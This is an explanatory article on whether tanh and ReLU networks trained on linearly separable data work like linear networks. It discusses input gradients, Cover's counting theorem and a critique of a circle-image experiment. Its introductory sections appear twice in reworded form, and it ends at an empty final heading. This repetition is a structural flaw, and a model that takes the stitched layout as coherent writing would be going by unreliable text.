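# Do nonlinear neural networks trained on linearly separable data behave like linear ones, and how can their hidden units show it?

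## What would it mean for a nonlinear network to behave like a linear one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into one or more output numbers. In a classification task, the outputs determine which class the network assigns to the input. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples with known classes. Between the inputs and the outputs are one or more layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function.

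The units in a linear network only add up weighted inputs, so the network can draw only flat boundaries between classes. The units in a nonlinear network also pass that sum through a nonlinear activation function, and with enough of these units the network can draw very complicated boundaries. A nonlinear network can also solve tasks that need only a flat boundary, but it is not obvious whether it then works inside much as a linear network does or still uses its nonlinearity. Finding out requires a definition of "behaving like a linear network", and several reasonable definitions conflict.

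### Units, layers and flat boundaries

Three activation functions recur in research on this question. Tanh maps any sum to a value between -1 and 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line (tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997), but at a sum of 3 it is already 0.995, and larger sums hardly change it. A tanh unit in that state is saturated. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU also leaves positive sums unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a small positive number, such as 0.1.

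A unit with a nonlinear activation function can still behave linearly on the inputs it receives. If a ReLU unit's input sum is never negative, the unit passes it on unchanged and is in effect linear. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) uses this to shrink networks. From the second hidden layer onward, a ReLU unit receives only the outputs of other ReLU units, which are never negative. If its weights and added constant are not negative either, its sum can never be negative, and an engineer can remove the unit. A tanh unit is approximately linear if its sums all stay close to zero.

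Stacking linear layers adds nothing to what a network can compute. If x is the list of inputs, W1 is the table (matrix) of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W2 is the matrix of weights from the hidden units to the outputs, then the output is W2(W1 x). This equals (W2 W1)x, and W2 W1 is a single matrix. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, give this as one of two reasons why people often found linear units uninteresting.

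*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deep linear network is linear in its inputs but highly nonlinear in its weights, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Such networks therefore keep many of the training behaviours of ordinary deep networks while remaining simple enough to solve analytically. The paper distinguishes them from networks that are "linearised" in their weights, which may still be highly nonlinear in their inputs. The comparison on separable data concerns linearity in the inputs.

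Data with two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all samples of one class from all samples of the other. The boundary is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. If each sample x has a label y of +1 or -1, the data are separable by a boundary through the origin when there are weights w* such that y(w*·x) is positive for every sample, where w*·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. A linear network can classify such data without error, so a nonlinear network has more capacity than it needs to fit the labels. The natural comparison is a matched linear network, which has the same shape but no nonlinearity and is trained from scratch on the same data.

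### The input gradient

One quantity measures how far a network is from being linear. The input gradient, or Jacobian, is the change in an output per small change in each input, at a given input. For a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, the output is

f(x) = W2 s(W1 x),

where s is the activation function, acting on each hidden unit's sum separately. Now change the input by a small amount δ. The sums arriving at the hidden units change by W1 δ. Each hidden unit multiplies its own change by the slope of s at the sum it currently has, which is s'. The output weights W2 then add up the results. Putting the steps in order gives

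J(x) = W2 diag(s'(W1 x)) W1,

where diag(...) stands for a matrix with the units' slopes down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In deeper networks the pattern repeats: *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training* (2018) writes the gradient as a product with one slope matrix and one weight matrix for every hidden layer. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses the same slope matrices to build a linear stand-in for a network around one chosen input.

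In a linear network every slope is 1, so the gradient is W2 W1 at every input x. In a nonlinear network the slopes depend on x. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 when its summed input is 0 and about 0.01 when it is 3, so a saturated unit contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

A constant gradient is exactly what linearity means. One direction is immediate, since a linear function has the same slope everywhere. For the other, suppose the gradient equals the same matrix A at every input. Walk in a straight line from the origin to x and add up the small changes in output along the way. Each step contributes A times the step, the steps add up to x, and so f(x) = f(0) + Ax. The activation functions above all give zero at zero, so without added constants f(0) is zero and f(x) = Ax. (ReLU and leaky ReLU have no slope exactly at their bend, but those inputs form too thin a set to upset the argument.)

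The argument depends on the gradient at every point along the way, but experimenters usually measure it only at their samples. For example, the single-input function x + ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) has slope 1 below zero, 2 between zero and one, and 1 above one. If no sample falls between zero and one, every measured gradient is 1, yet the function is not linear, because the part above one sits one unit higher than a straight continuation of the part below zero. Finding the same gradient at every sample is therefore evidence that a function is linear but not proof, whereas any difference between samples proves that it is nonlinear.

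### Four ways in which two networks can agree

In the weakest sense, a nonlinear network behaves like a linear one if both assign every sample in a data set to the same class. This is easy to achieve on linearly separable training data, because any two networks that train to zero error agree on every training sample, whatever they do elsewhere. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, warn that high agreement on a given set of inputs may only mean that those inputs are easy to classify. They add that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal the differences between networks.

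Agreement on the decision boundary is a stricter requirement. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, so two networks that share it give the same label to every possible input, including those nobody has collected. A nonlinear network with a straight boundary makes the same decisions as *some* linear network, but not necessarily the matched linear network trained on the same data, whose boundary may be tilted differently.

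Two networks agree on the output function if they produce the same output numbers, not only the same classes, at every input. Networks that agree on the output function also agree on the boundary, and networks that agree on the boundary also agree on labels, but neither implication holds in reverse. The size of the output can matter a good deal even when the labels are easy, because most training procedures push outputs towards particular values. In *How and what to learn*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish the "goal of classification", which is met when each output has the right sign, from the "goal of training", which is met only when each output also has a prescribed size d.

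These goals can differ even with a single input and three samples, at -1, 1 and 2, labeled -, + and +. The linear function f(x) = x gives every sample the right sign. But if the target outputs are exactly -1, 1 and 1, no straight line passes through all three points, while tanh(3x) comes within half a percent of each target. So nonlinearity may help a network fit its targets even on data that a linear network classifies perfectly. I think this is the main reason the question is not trivial.

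## What would it mean for a nonlinear network to behave like a linear one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into one or more output numbers. In a classification task, the outputs determine which class the network assigns to the input. Training changes the weights gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples with known classes. One or more layers of hidden units lie between the inputs and the outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function.

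The units in a linear network only add up weighted inputs, so the network can separate classes only with flat boundaries. A nonlinear network also passes each sum through an activation function whose graph is not a straight line, and with enough units it can form very complicated boundaries. Some tasks need only a flat boundary, and it is not obvious how a nonlinear network solves them. It might work internally much as a linear network does, or it might still make use of its nonlinearity. To find out which, we need to define "behaving like a linear network", and several reasonable definitions conflict.

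### Units, layers and flat boundaries

Three activation functions recur in research on this question. The function tanh maps any sum to a value between -1 and 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line (tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997), but at a sum of 3 it reaches 0.995, and a tanh unit is called saturated when, as here, increasing the sum further hardly changes the output. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU also passes positive sums on unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a small positive number, such as 0.1.

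A unit with a nonlinear activation function behaves linearly if its inputs stay in a range where the function is linear. For example, a ReLU unit that only receives sums of zero or more passes them all on unchanged. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) shrinks networks by removing such units. From the second hidden layer onward, a ReLU unit receives only the outputs of other ReLU units, which are never negative. If its weights and bias are not negative either, its sum can never fall below zero, so it can be removed. A tanh unit is approximately linear if its sums all stay close to zero.

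A network made of several linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. If x is the list of inputs, W1 is the table (matrix) of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W2 is the matrix of weights from the hidden units to the outputs, then the output is W2(W1 x). This equals (W2 W1)x, and W2 W1 is a single matrix. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, give this as one reason people often found linear units uninteresting.

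*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deep linear network is linear in its inputs but highly nonlinear in its weights, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Such networks therefore keep many of the training behaviours of ordinary deep networks while remaining simple enough to solve analytically. The paper also describes a simplification that makes a network linear in its weights but can leave it strongly nonlinear in its inputs. The comparison on separable data concerns linearity in the inputs.

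Data with two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all samples of one class from all samples of the other. The boundary is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. Give each sample, with inputs x, a label y of +1 or -1. A boundary through the origin separates the data if there are weights w* such that y(w*·x) is positive for every sample, where w*·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. A linear network can classify such data without error, so a nonlinear network has more capacity than the labels require. The natural comparison is a matched linear network, which has the same shape but no nonlinearity and is trained from scratch on the same data.

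### The input gradient

The input gradient, or Jacobian, is the change in an output per small change in each input, at a given input. For a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, the output is

f(x) = W2 s(W1 x),

where s is the activation function, acting on each hidden unit's sum separately. Now change the input by a small amount δ. The sums arriving at the hidden units change by W1 δ. Each hidden unit multiplies its own change by the slope of s at its current sum, written s'. The output weights W2 then add up the results. Putting the steps in order gives

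J(x) = W2 diag(s'(W1 x)) W1,

where diag(...) stands for a matrix with the units' slopes down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In deeper networks the pattern repeats: *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training* (2018) writes the gradient across the hidden layers as a product with one slope matrix and one weight matrix for each. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses the same slope matrices to build a linear stand-in for a network around one chosen input.

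In a linear network, every unit has a slope of 1 and the gradient is W2 W1 at every input x. In a nonlinear network, the slopes depend on x. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 when its summed input is 0 but only about 0.01 when it is 3, so a saturated unit contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

The gradient is the same at every input only if the function is linear. To see why, suppose it equals one fixed matrix A everywhere. Walk in a straight line from the origin to x and add up the small changes in output along the way. Each step contributes A times the step, the steps add up to x, and so f(x) = f(0) + Ax. The activation functions above all give zero at zero, so without added constants f(0) is zero and f(x) = Ax. (ReLU and leaky ReLU have no slope exactly at their bend, but those inputs form too thin a set to upset the argument.)

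The argument requires the gradient along the whole path, but an experimenter may have it only at the samples. For example, the one-input function x + ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) has slope 1 below zero, 2 between zero and one, and 1 above one. If no sample falls between zero and one, every measured gradient is 1, yet the function is not linear, because its right-hand part is one unit higher than a straight continuation of its left-hand part. Gradients that differ between samples therefore prove that a function is nonlinear, but finding the same gradient at every sample is not quite enough to prove that it is linear.

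### Four ways in which two networks can agree

The weakest sense in which a nonlinear network can behave like a linear one is that both assign every sample in a data set to the same class. On linearly separable data this is easy to achieve, because any two networks that train to zero error agree on every training sample, even if they differ elsewhere. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that high agreement on a set of inputs may only mean that those inputs are easy to classify, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences between networks.

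Agreement on the decision boundary is a stricter requirement. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, so two networks with the same boundary and the same classes on either side give the same label to every possible input, including those nobody has collected. A nonlinear network with a straight boundary makes the same decisions as *some* linear network, but not necessarily the matched one, whose boundary may have a different tilt.

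Two networks agree on the output function if they produce the same output numbers, and not only the same classes, at every input. Networks that agree on outputs also agree on the boundary, and networks that agree on the boundary also agree on labels, but neither converse holds. The size of the output can matter a good deal even when the labels are easy, because training may push outputs towards particular values. In *How and what to learn* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a network reaches the "goal of classification" when its outputs have the right signs, and the "goal of training" only when each output also has a prescribed size, d.

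A nonlinear network may benefit from its nonlinearity even on data that a linear network classifies perfectly. Suppose a network has one input and three training samples, at -1, 1 and 2, with labels -, + and +. The linear function f(x) = x gives every sample the right sign. But if the network is trained to output exactly -1, 1 and 1, no straight line passes through all three targets, while tanh(3x) comes within half a percent of each.

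Agreement on hidden-unit organisation concerns which units respond to which inputs and how much each contributes to the output. Two networks can produce the same outputs without agreeing in this way, even if both are linear. Suppose two linear networks must output the first of two inputs, x1. One has hidden units that compute x1 and x2, and its output takes the first and ignores the second. The other has hidden units that compute x1 + x2 and x1 - x2, and its output adds half of each. Both return x1 exactly, but only one hidden unit contributes to the output in the first network, while both contribute in the second. Baldi and Hornik state the general rule that multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the hidden layer of a linear network is never unique.

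Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on a task. They find that the hidden responses can take almost any form. In a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden responses to the items in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. Among solutions with the smallest total weights, the data fix how similar the hidden responses to any two items are, although the roles of single units can still mix. The same hidden responses can also support different functions. A difference between the hidden units of a linear and a nonlinear network therefore means little unless we know how much the hidden units of two linear networks would differ.

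### An example with two hidden units

Two leaky ReLU units are enough to pull these standards apart. Let the activation function s have slope 1 for positive sums and 0.1 for negative ones, and let the output be

f(x) = s(w·x) - s(u·x),

where w and u are the units' weight vectors and x has two inputs, x1 and x2. This is the smallest case of the network that Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, analyse.

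If w = (1, 0) and u = (-1, 0), the units receive x1 and -x1. When x1 is positive, the first unit gives x1 and the second gives -0.1 x1, so the output, which is the first minus the second, is 1.1 x1. When x1 is negative, the first unit gives 0.1 x1 and the second gives -x1, and the output is again 1.1 x1. Both units change slope at x1 = 0, but the changes cancel in the output. The input gradient in the x1 direction is s'(x1) + s'(-x1), which is always 1.1 because one slope is 1 and the other is 0.1. The network therefore gives the same outputs as a linear network with a single hidden unit, even though each of its own hidden units is nonlinear.

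If we lengthen one weight vector to w = (2, 0), the output is 2x1 + 0.1x1 = 2.1x1 for positive x1 and 0.2x1 + x1 = 1.2x1 for negative x1. The output still changes sign at x1 = 0, so the boundary is the same vertical line and every input keeps its label. But the output's slope now changes at that line, from 1.2 to 2.1. We cannot distinguish this network from the balanced one, or from a linear one, by its predicted classes alone, but we can by measuring the input gradient once on each side of the boundary.

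The boundary would also be straight for other values of w and u. Leaky ReLU always rises, so s(w·x) exceeds s(u·x) exactly when w·x exceeds u·x, and the boundary is the flat set where the two sums are equal. Sarussi and colleagues extend this to many units, provided that the units cluster around two weight vectors according to the sign of their output weight. The argument also works for tanh, which always rises, although the output of a balanced tanh pair, 2 tanh(x1), is a curved function of x1.

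The argument fails for plain ReLU because it is constant for negative sums. Sarussi and colleagues compare leaky and plain ReLU with w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). With leaky ReLU, the boundary is the diagonal x1 = x2. With plain ReLU, both units output zero when both inputs are negative, so the network's output is zero across that quarter of the plane. No straight line then separates the classes, whichever class we assign to zero.

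### Separable by accident

With few samples and many inputs, data can be linearly separable even if the labels are pure noise. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how often this happens. Take n points with m inputs each and label them by tossing a fair coin for every point. If the points are in general position, which means that no group of m or fewer is linearly dependent, then the chance that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes is

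P(n, m) = [C(n-1, 0) + C(n-1, 1) + ... + C(n-1, m-1)] / 2^(n-1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and zero if b is larger than a. This is also the chance of getting at most m - 1 heads in n - 1 tosses of a fair coin. The underlying count is much older than neural networks: Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit it to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

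Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that starts by adding a new point to n points that a boundary already separates. If some separating boundary can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the point in either class, so the old labelling yields two separable labellings. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of separable labellings of n + 1 points in m dimensions is the number for n points in m dimensions plus the number for n points in m - 1 dimensions. Repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum.

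With 100 inputs, any labelling of 100 points is separable. The chance that a random labelling is separable is still above 0.9999 at 150 points, exactly one half at 200, and below one in a thousand at 250. The chance is always one half at n = 2m, so Cover describes the capacity as two patterns per adjustable weight. A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one more adjustable number, so m + 1 replaces m in the formula.

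Cover also studied how well the training points determine the class of a new one. A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training data put it in different classes. For 200 training points with 100 inputs each, a randomly chosen separable labelling, and a boundary that need not pass through the origin, Cover's formula gives a new point about a 90% chance of being ambiguous. So even two linear classifiers can agree on every training label and still disagree widely on new data.

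37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, which never holds in practice. The formula therefore can't predict whether real data will be separable, but it is still a useful baseline. Separability is no evidence that the classes have a simple arrangement when a data set has fewer points than inputs, but it is hard to attribute to chance when there are many times more points than inputs. Comparing the two numbers is worthwhile for small data sets, such as the sonar echoes that researchers have used to test for nonlinearity.

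The formula also requires general position, which artificial data can easily violate. Feng and colleagues built three 10,000-pixel images of a circle that differed only in the circle's brightness, which was 1, 2 or 3. With three points and 10,000 inputs, the formula would make every labelling separable. But the middle image is the average of the other two, so any linear score for it is the average of theirs. If the other two fall on the same side of a flat boundary, the middle one does too, so no linear network can separate it from them.

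## What do hidden units and sensitivity maps show when the two networks are trained side by side?

Feng and colleagues also made an easier set of circle images, in which the circles do not overlap and a linear network can tell all three images apart. They trained linear and tanh networks on this set and compared the organisation of their weights and hidden units. Pictures of the weights leading to each output look alike in all the networks, while pictures for smaller groups of hidden units partly differ. But neither the pictures nor the accompanying counts reflect saturation, which makes a tanh unit nonlinear, so the similarities are weaker evidence than they seem that the tanh networks behave like linear ones.

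### Three networks and nine targets

As in the overlapping set, the circles in the three 100 by 100 images have brightness 1, 2 and 3, respectively, but they are now in separate places. The background has brightness -1. The 10,000 pixel values feed into 200 hidden units without biases, which feed into three outputs, one for each image. The first output should equal d for the first image and -d for the other two. The other outputs follow the same rule, so the network has nine targets.

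Feng and colleagues compared a linear network with d = 20 to tanh networks with d = 20 and d = 200. They trained 16 copies of each and averaged the resulting pictures. They trained the networks by random search, in which a program replaces a weight with a random value between -1 and 1 and keeps the change only if the error does not rise. Most researchers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

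A large d is hard for a tanh network to reach, but not for a linear one. Multiplying a linear network's output weights by ten makes its outputs ten times larger and changes nothing else. A tanh unit never gives more than 1, so 200 of them with output weights of at most 1 cannot produce an output above 200. In practice, the outputs of the tanh network with d = 200 all levelled off at about 100.

### Weight paths, maps and population counts

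A weight path runs from one input through one hidden unit to one output, and its strength is the product of its two weights. If the weights are 0.5 and -0.4, the strength is -0.2, so a brighter pixel lowers the output along that path. The circle network has six million paths, with 200 between each pixel and each output. Adding up those 200 strengths gives one number per pixel for each output. The 10,000 numbers for one output, arranged as an image, form its weight-product map, which Feng and colleagues call a radiograph. The same numbers make up one row of the matrix W2 W1.

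We can also add up only the paths that run through a chosen group of hidden units, which gives that group's sensitivity map. If every hidden unit belongs to exactly one group, these maps add up to the output's sensitivity map.

Researchers in other fields call this sum the connection weight approach. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, use it to estimate how much each metabolite (a small molecule that cells make) contributes to a classification. The sums describe a linear network exactly, but Mendez and colleagues explain that in a nonlinear network the sums give only the relative size and direction of each input's contribution.

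Summed weight products can still be useful. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested several methods on simulated data in which the importance of every input was known. The ranking from summed weight products had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. However, the guide to the R package NeuralNetTools warns against comparing the values between models. Feng and colleagues mostly compare signs and patterns, which avoids differences of scale but not the effects of saturation, as we will see.

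The second measure is the population count. A hidden unit's contribution to an output is its activity multiplied by its output weight. For a given output, each hidden unit goes into the group of the image for which its contribution is largest, and the population count is the number of units in each group. The three counts add up to 200. A unit can belong to different groups for different outputs, because it has a separate weight to each.

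### The output maps have the same signs

The maps are nearly uniform within each of four zones: the shared background and the positions of the three circles. Four signs, one per zone, are thus enough to describe a map, and Feng and colleagues report the same four signs for each output in all three networks.

For the first output, they report negative weights for the background, positive weights for the first circle's place, and negative weights for the other two places. Multiplying the sign of a zone's weights by its brightness shows whether the zone raises or lowers the output. In the first image, the background and the two empty circle places are dark (-1) and have negative weights, so they raise the output. The first circle is bright and has positive weights, so it also raises the output.

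In the second image, the first circle's position is dark, so it now pushes the output down. The second circle also pushes the output down, because it is bright and the weights there are negative. The other two zones still push it up. The third image works the same way, with the third circle taking the role of the second. Only the first circle's position pushes the output up for the first image and down for the other two. If the weights there are large enough, the output has the right sign for all three images.

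The reported signs do not fit the exact targets, though. Let g be the sum of the map over the background, and let a1, a2 and a3 be its sums over the circles' places. In a linear network, meeting the three targets for the first output means that

-g + a1 - a2 - a3 = d,

-g - a1 + 2a2 - a3 = -d,

-g - a1 - a2 + 3a3 = -d.

The solution is a1 = d - 6g, a2 = -4g and a3 = -3g, so the background must have the opposite sign to the second and third circles. The paper gives all three a minus sign. Averaging over 16 copies cannot explain this discrepancy, because an average of exact solutions also satisfies the equations. Either the paper reports the wrong sign for the background or the outputs did not match their targets. The signs for the second and third outputs are compatible with the targets.

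Every map shows the outlines of all three circles, which Feng and colleagues call a "holographic" structure. But recognisable pictures do not imply that a network is linear. *Recurrent Spiking Neural Network Learning Based on a Competitive Maximization* multiplies two weight matrices of a network whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, and this also produces recognisable pictures of the digits the network had learned.

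### The groups of hidden units partly differ

Feng and colleagues then split each output's map by population group. These are the signs for the first output in the tanh network with d = 20:

| Group | Background | Circle 1 | Circle 2 | Circle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution for image 1 | - | + | - | - |
| Largest contribution for image 2 | + | + | + | - |
| Largest contribution for image 3 | + | + | - | + |

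The first group can classify the images on its own, for the reason given above. The other two groups help bring the first output to -d when it should be negative. The second group does this for the third image, when all four zones of its map push the output down, and the third group does the same for the second image. Both groups also seem to work against the first, since the second group, for example, contributes most when the second image appears, and the output should then be negative. Feng and colleagues call such units auxiliary. In their account, the classifying units give the outputs the right signs, and training adjusts the numbers of auxiliary units until the outputs also have the right size.

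The group maps of the linear network are similar to those of the tanh network with d = 20. In the tanh network with d = 200, the background has the opposite sign in almost all the group maps. This change does not show in the output maps because they add the groups together. For example, background values of -3, 1 and 1 add up to -1, and so do 1, -1 and -1, although every sign has changed. This is the clearest internal difference that Feng and colleagues found on the non-overlapping circles, but it is between two tanh networks with different targets, not between the tanh and linear networks at the same d.

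Sorting the hidden units would produce part of the pattern in the table even without training. If we took units with random weights and selected those that contribute most for the second image, their path strengths would, on average, be positive in the second circle's place and negative in the first and third. The table differs from this in the first circle's place, where all three groups have a plus, and in the background, which doesn't affect the sorting. The signs in these two places, and the reversal at d = 200, are therefore better evidence of what training did.

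The counts need a similar baseline, because even an untrained network has units in every group. The circles are brighter than the background by 2, 3 and 4, so a random unit's contribution varies most with the third circle. If the circles are equally large and the starting weights are independent with an average of zero, the expected counts are about 58, 67 and 75. Feng and colleagues found that the group matching an output was the largest, but that many units belonged to the other two, and they took this as a sign of specialisation. Only a shift away from the expected counts suggests that training organised the units.

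This division of labour is not necessary for reaching the targets at d = 20, although Feng and colleagues argue that it is. A single linear hidden unit can satisfy the three equations above, so three units, one per output, can meet all nine targets. A tanh network can meet them with 60 units. Twenty of these give 1 for the first image and -1 for the others, and connect to the first output with weights of 1, which makes that output exactly 20, -20 and -20. The other two outputs have 20 units each, and the remaining 140 units can have output weights of zero.

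The claim is right for larger outputs. If each tanh unit contributed to only one output, 200 units could bring all three outputs to no more than about 67. Beyond that, the outputs must share units, so some units must contribute to an output whose image they do not single out. The auxiliary units at d = 20 probably result from the training method instead. A random search is much more likely to find weights that make all the units contribute a little than weights that leave most of them inactive, because there are far more settings of the first kind.

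### Why the maps do not register saturation

The weight-product map is closely related to the input gradient. If a hidden unit computes tanh(kh), where h is its summed input and k is a fixed number called the gain, its slope at h = 0 is k. Without biases, every hidden sum is zero when the input is zero. The input gradient there is

J(0) = k W2 W1,

which is the weight-product map multiplied by a constant. The map therefore describes how the network responds to small changes around an image in which every pixel is zero. None of the training images is close to this, since even their backgrounds have a brightness of -1.

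Two tanh networks with the same weight product can give different outputs. In this example, each network has one input, one hidden unit and a gain of 1. The first has an input weight of 0.1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has these weights swapped. Both have a weight product of 0.1, so a linear network with either set of weights would turn an input of 5 into 0.5. The first tanh network gives 0.46, which is close, but the second gives 0.10 because its hidden unit is saturated.

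Feng and colleagues treat the response they calculate from the map as proportional to the network's actual output. This is a good approximation if the hidden sums, multiplied by the gain, stay small. For a product of 0.5, tanh is 8% below its linear approximation, and for a product of 1 it is 24% below.

In the network with d = 200, the sums cannot have stayed small, because its outputs reached about 100 in magnitude, the most that all nine can reach together. Four sets of 50 saturated units can produce these outputs. Three of the sets each give 1 for a different image and -1 for the other two, and the fourth gives 1 for every image. The first output adds the set for the first image and subtracts the other three, giving 100 for the first image and -100 for the second and third. The other outputs work in the same way.

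No other arrangement does better. This follows from a weighted sum of the nine outputs, in which each output counts as positive if it has the right sign and negative otherwise. The three outputs that should be d are multiplied by 2, and the six that should be -d are multiplied by 3. If all nine have the right sign and size 100, the sum is 2,400. A single hidden unit can add at most 12, and only if it is fully saturated on every image and its output weights all have size 1. Reaching 2,400 therefore takes all 200 units, each adding the full 12.

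Nearly every hidden unit in the d = 200 network must therefore have been close to saturation on every training image. This tanh network's output maps have the same signs as the linear network's even though the size of its outputs shows that it does not work linearly, so the matching signs are not evidence of linearity. Saturation would also have made the input gradient at the training images far smaller than the map suggests. At d = 20, the outputs are only a fifth of the ceiling, and we cannot tell from them or from the maps whether the hidden units were saturated.

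Population counts have the same weakness. Tanh is an increasing function, so it doesn't change the order of a unit's responses to the three images. If a unit's input sums for the three images are 3, 4 and 5 and its output weight is positive, it is counted in the third image's group whether it is linear or not. But a linear unit with a gain of 1 responds with 3, 4 and 5, while a tanh unit responds with 0.995, 0.9993 and 0.9999, so its contribution is almost the same for all three images. In the arrangement with four sets of 50, three quarters of the units contribute almost equally to an output for at least two images. Which group they are counted in depends on differences far too small to affect the output.

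### Random search and limited weights

It is unclear how far these results carry over to networks trained by gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a similar random search that changes all the weights by small random amounts and rejects any change that raises the error. They proved that, on average, the weights then move in the same direction as in gradient descent. The result is exact only for vanishingly small changes, but their simulations showed that it can hold approximately for larger ones. Feng and colleagues instead replace a weight outright, which can move it from one end of its range to the other.

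Replacing weights could also leave a tanh network saturated after random search when it would be nearly linear after gradient descent, even if its outputs were the same. With 10,000 pixels and three images, the data leave most combinations of weights unconstrained, and random search may scatter them across the whole permitted range. A hidden unit whose weights are spread evenly between -1 and 1 receives a typical sum of about 58 from an image that is all background. Even a gain of 0.15, which Feng and colleagues used for handwritten digits, only reduces this to 8.7, where tanh is almost completely flat. Gradient descent from small starting weights need not produce such large sums.

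Theoretical work on random training mostly concerns accuracy on new data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied the extreme case of drawing complete sets of weights at random until one fits the data. For a simplified type of network, they proved that these solutions generalise worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Their result therefore gives the least reason to expect the two methods to agree when the training set is small, and the circle experiment has only three training images. But Feng and colleagues improve one network step by step, so neither result applies directly.

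Studies give mixed evidence on whether hidden units depend on the training method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared ordinary networks with ones from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks without gradients, and found radically different internal representations. But Picbreeder also evolved the wiring, so the training method was not the only difference. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks learned broad categories before narrow ones both with gradient descent and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful networks. Some features of learning evidently stay the same when the method changes, but nobody has shown that this is true of the grouping of hidden units in the circle experiment.

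The limit on the weights also matters. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a limit set at a multiple of the largest starting weight. The paper suggests that this may hardly reduce what large networks can compute, but leaves the question to future work. In the circle experiment, the limit does restrict the tanh network, because it stops the outputs at 100. With output weights of up to 2, the same hidden units could reach 200. So d = 200 is a severe demand only in combination with 200 hidden units and a weight limit of 1, and not for a network whose weights can grow freely.

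### A follow-up with standard software

No independent group appears to have repeated the circle experiment, but some of the same researchers have returned to the question. In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a tanh network and a matched linear network on handwritten digits using the standard software PyTorch. They made a third network by removing tanh from the trained tanh network and keeping its weights. This third network classifies images using only the weight-product maps, so it directly tests how much the maps capture. After training on small sets, all three networks were equally accurate on new digits, and their accuracies began to differ at the same training-set size.

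Equal accuracy is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures, but it depends only on the predicted labels, so it does not show that the hidden units were working in their linear range. For example, if a network has one tanh unit and no biases, removing tanh never changes the sign of the output, however saturated the unit is.

Instead of population counts, Lin and colleagues use a statistic that can handle many samples. For each hidden unit, they rank all the training images by the unit's summed input, reversing the order if its output weight is negative, and record the ranks of the images in the output's own class. If those images rank mostly near the top, the unit's weights have aligned with the class. The tanh and linear networks had closely matching rank distributions after training on 600 digits and clearly different ones after training on 60,000. The researchers note that functions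 such as tanh and ReLU do not change the ranks, which makes the statistic convenient to compute but means that matching ranks cannot rule out saturation.

The rank statistic can miss substantial differences between networks. Lin and colleagues trained a ten-layer ReLU network and a ten-layer linear network that ended with almost identical rank statistics, but the ReLU network classified 97.14% of new digits correctly and the linear network only 92.37%. They attribute the gap to combinations of hidden units that change the order of the samples, which a single tanh or ReLU unit cannot do.

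Lin and colleagues also withdraw part of the earlier interpretation. Feng and colleagues had distinguished a linear mode of learning, which extracts linearly separable features, from a nonlinear mode, which extracts the rest. Lin and colleagues write that they "incorrectly assumed" this division. It fails because order-changing combinations of units also improve accuracy on new samples when the data are linearly separable.

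## When does a network begin to use its nonlinearity?

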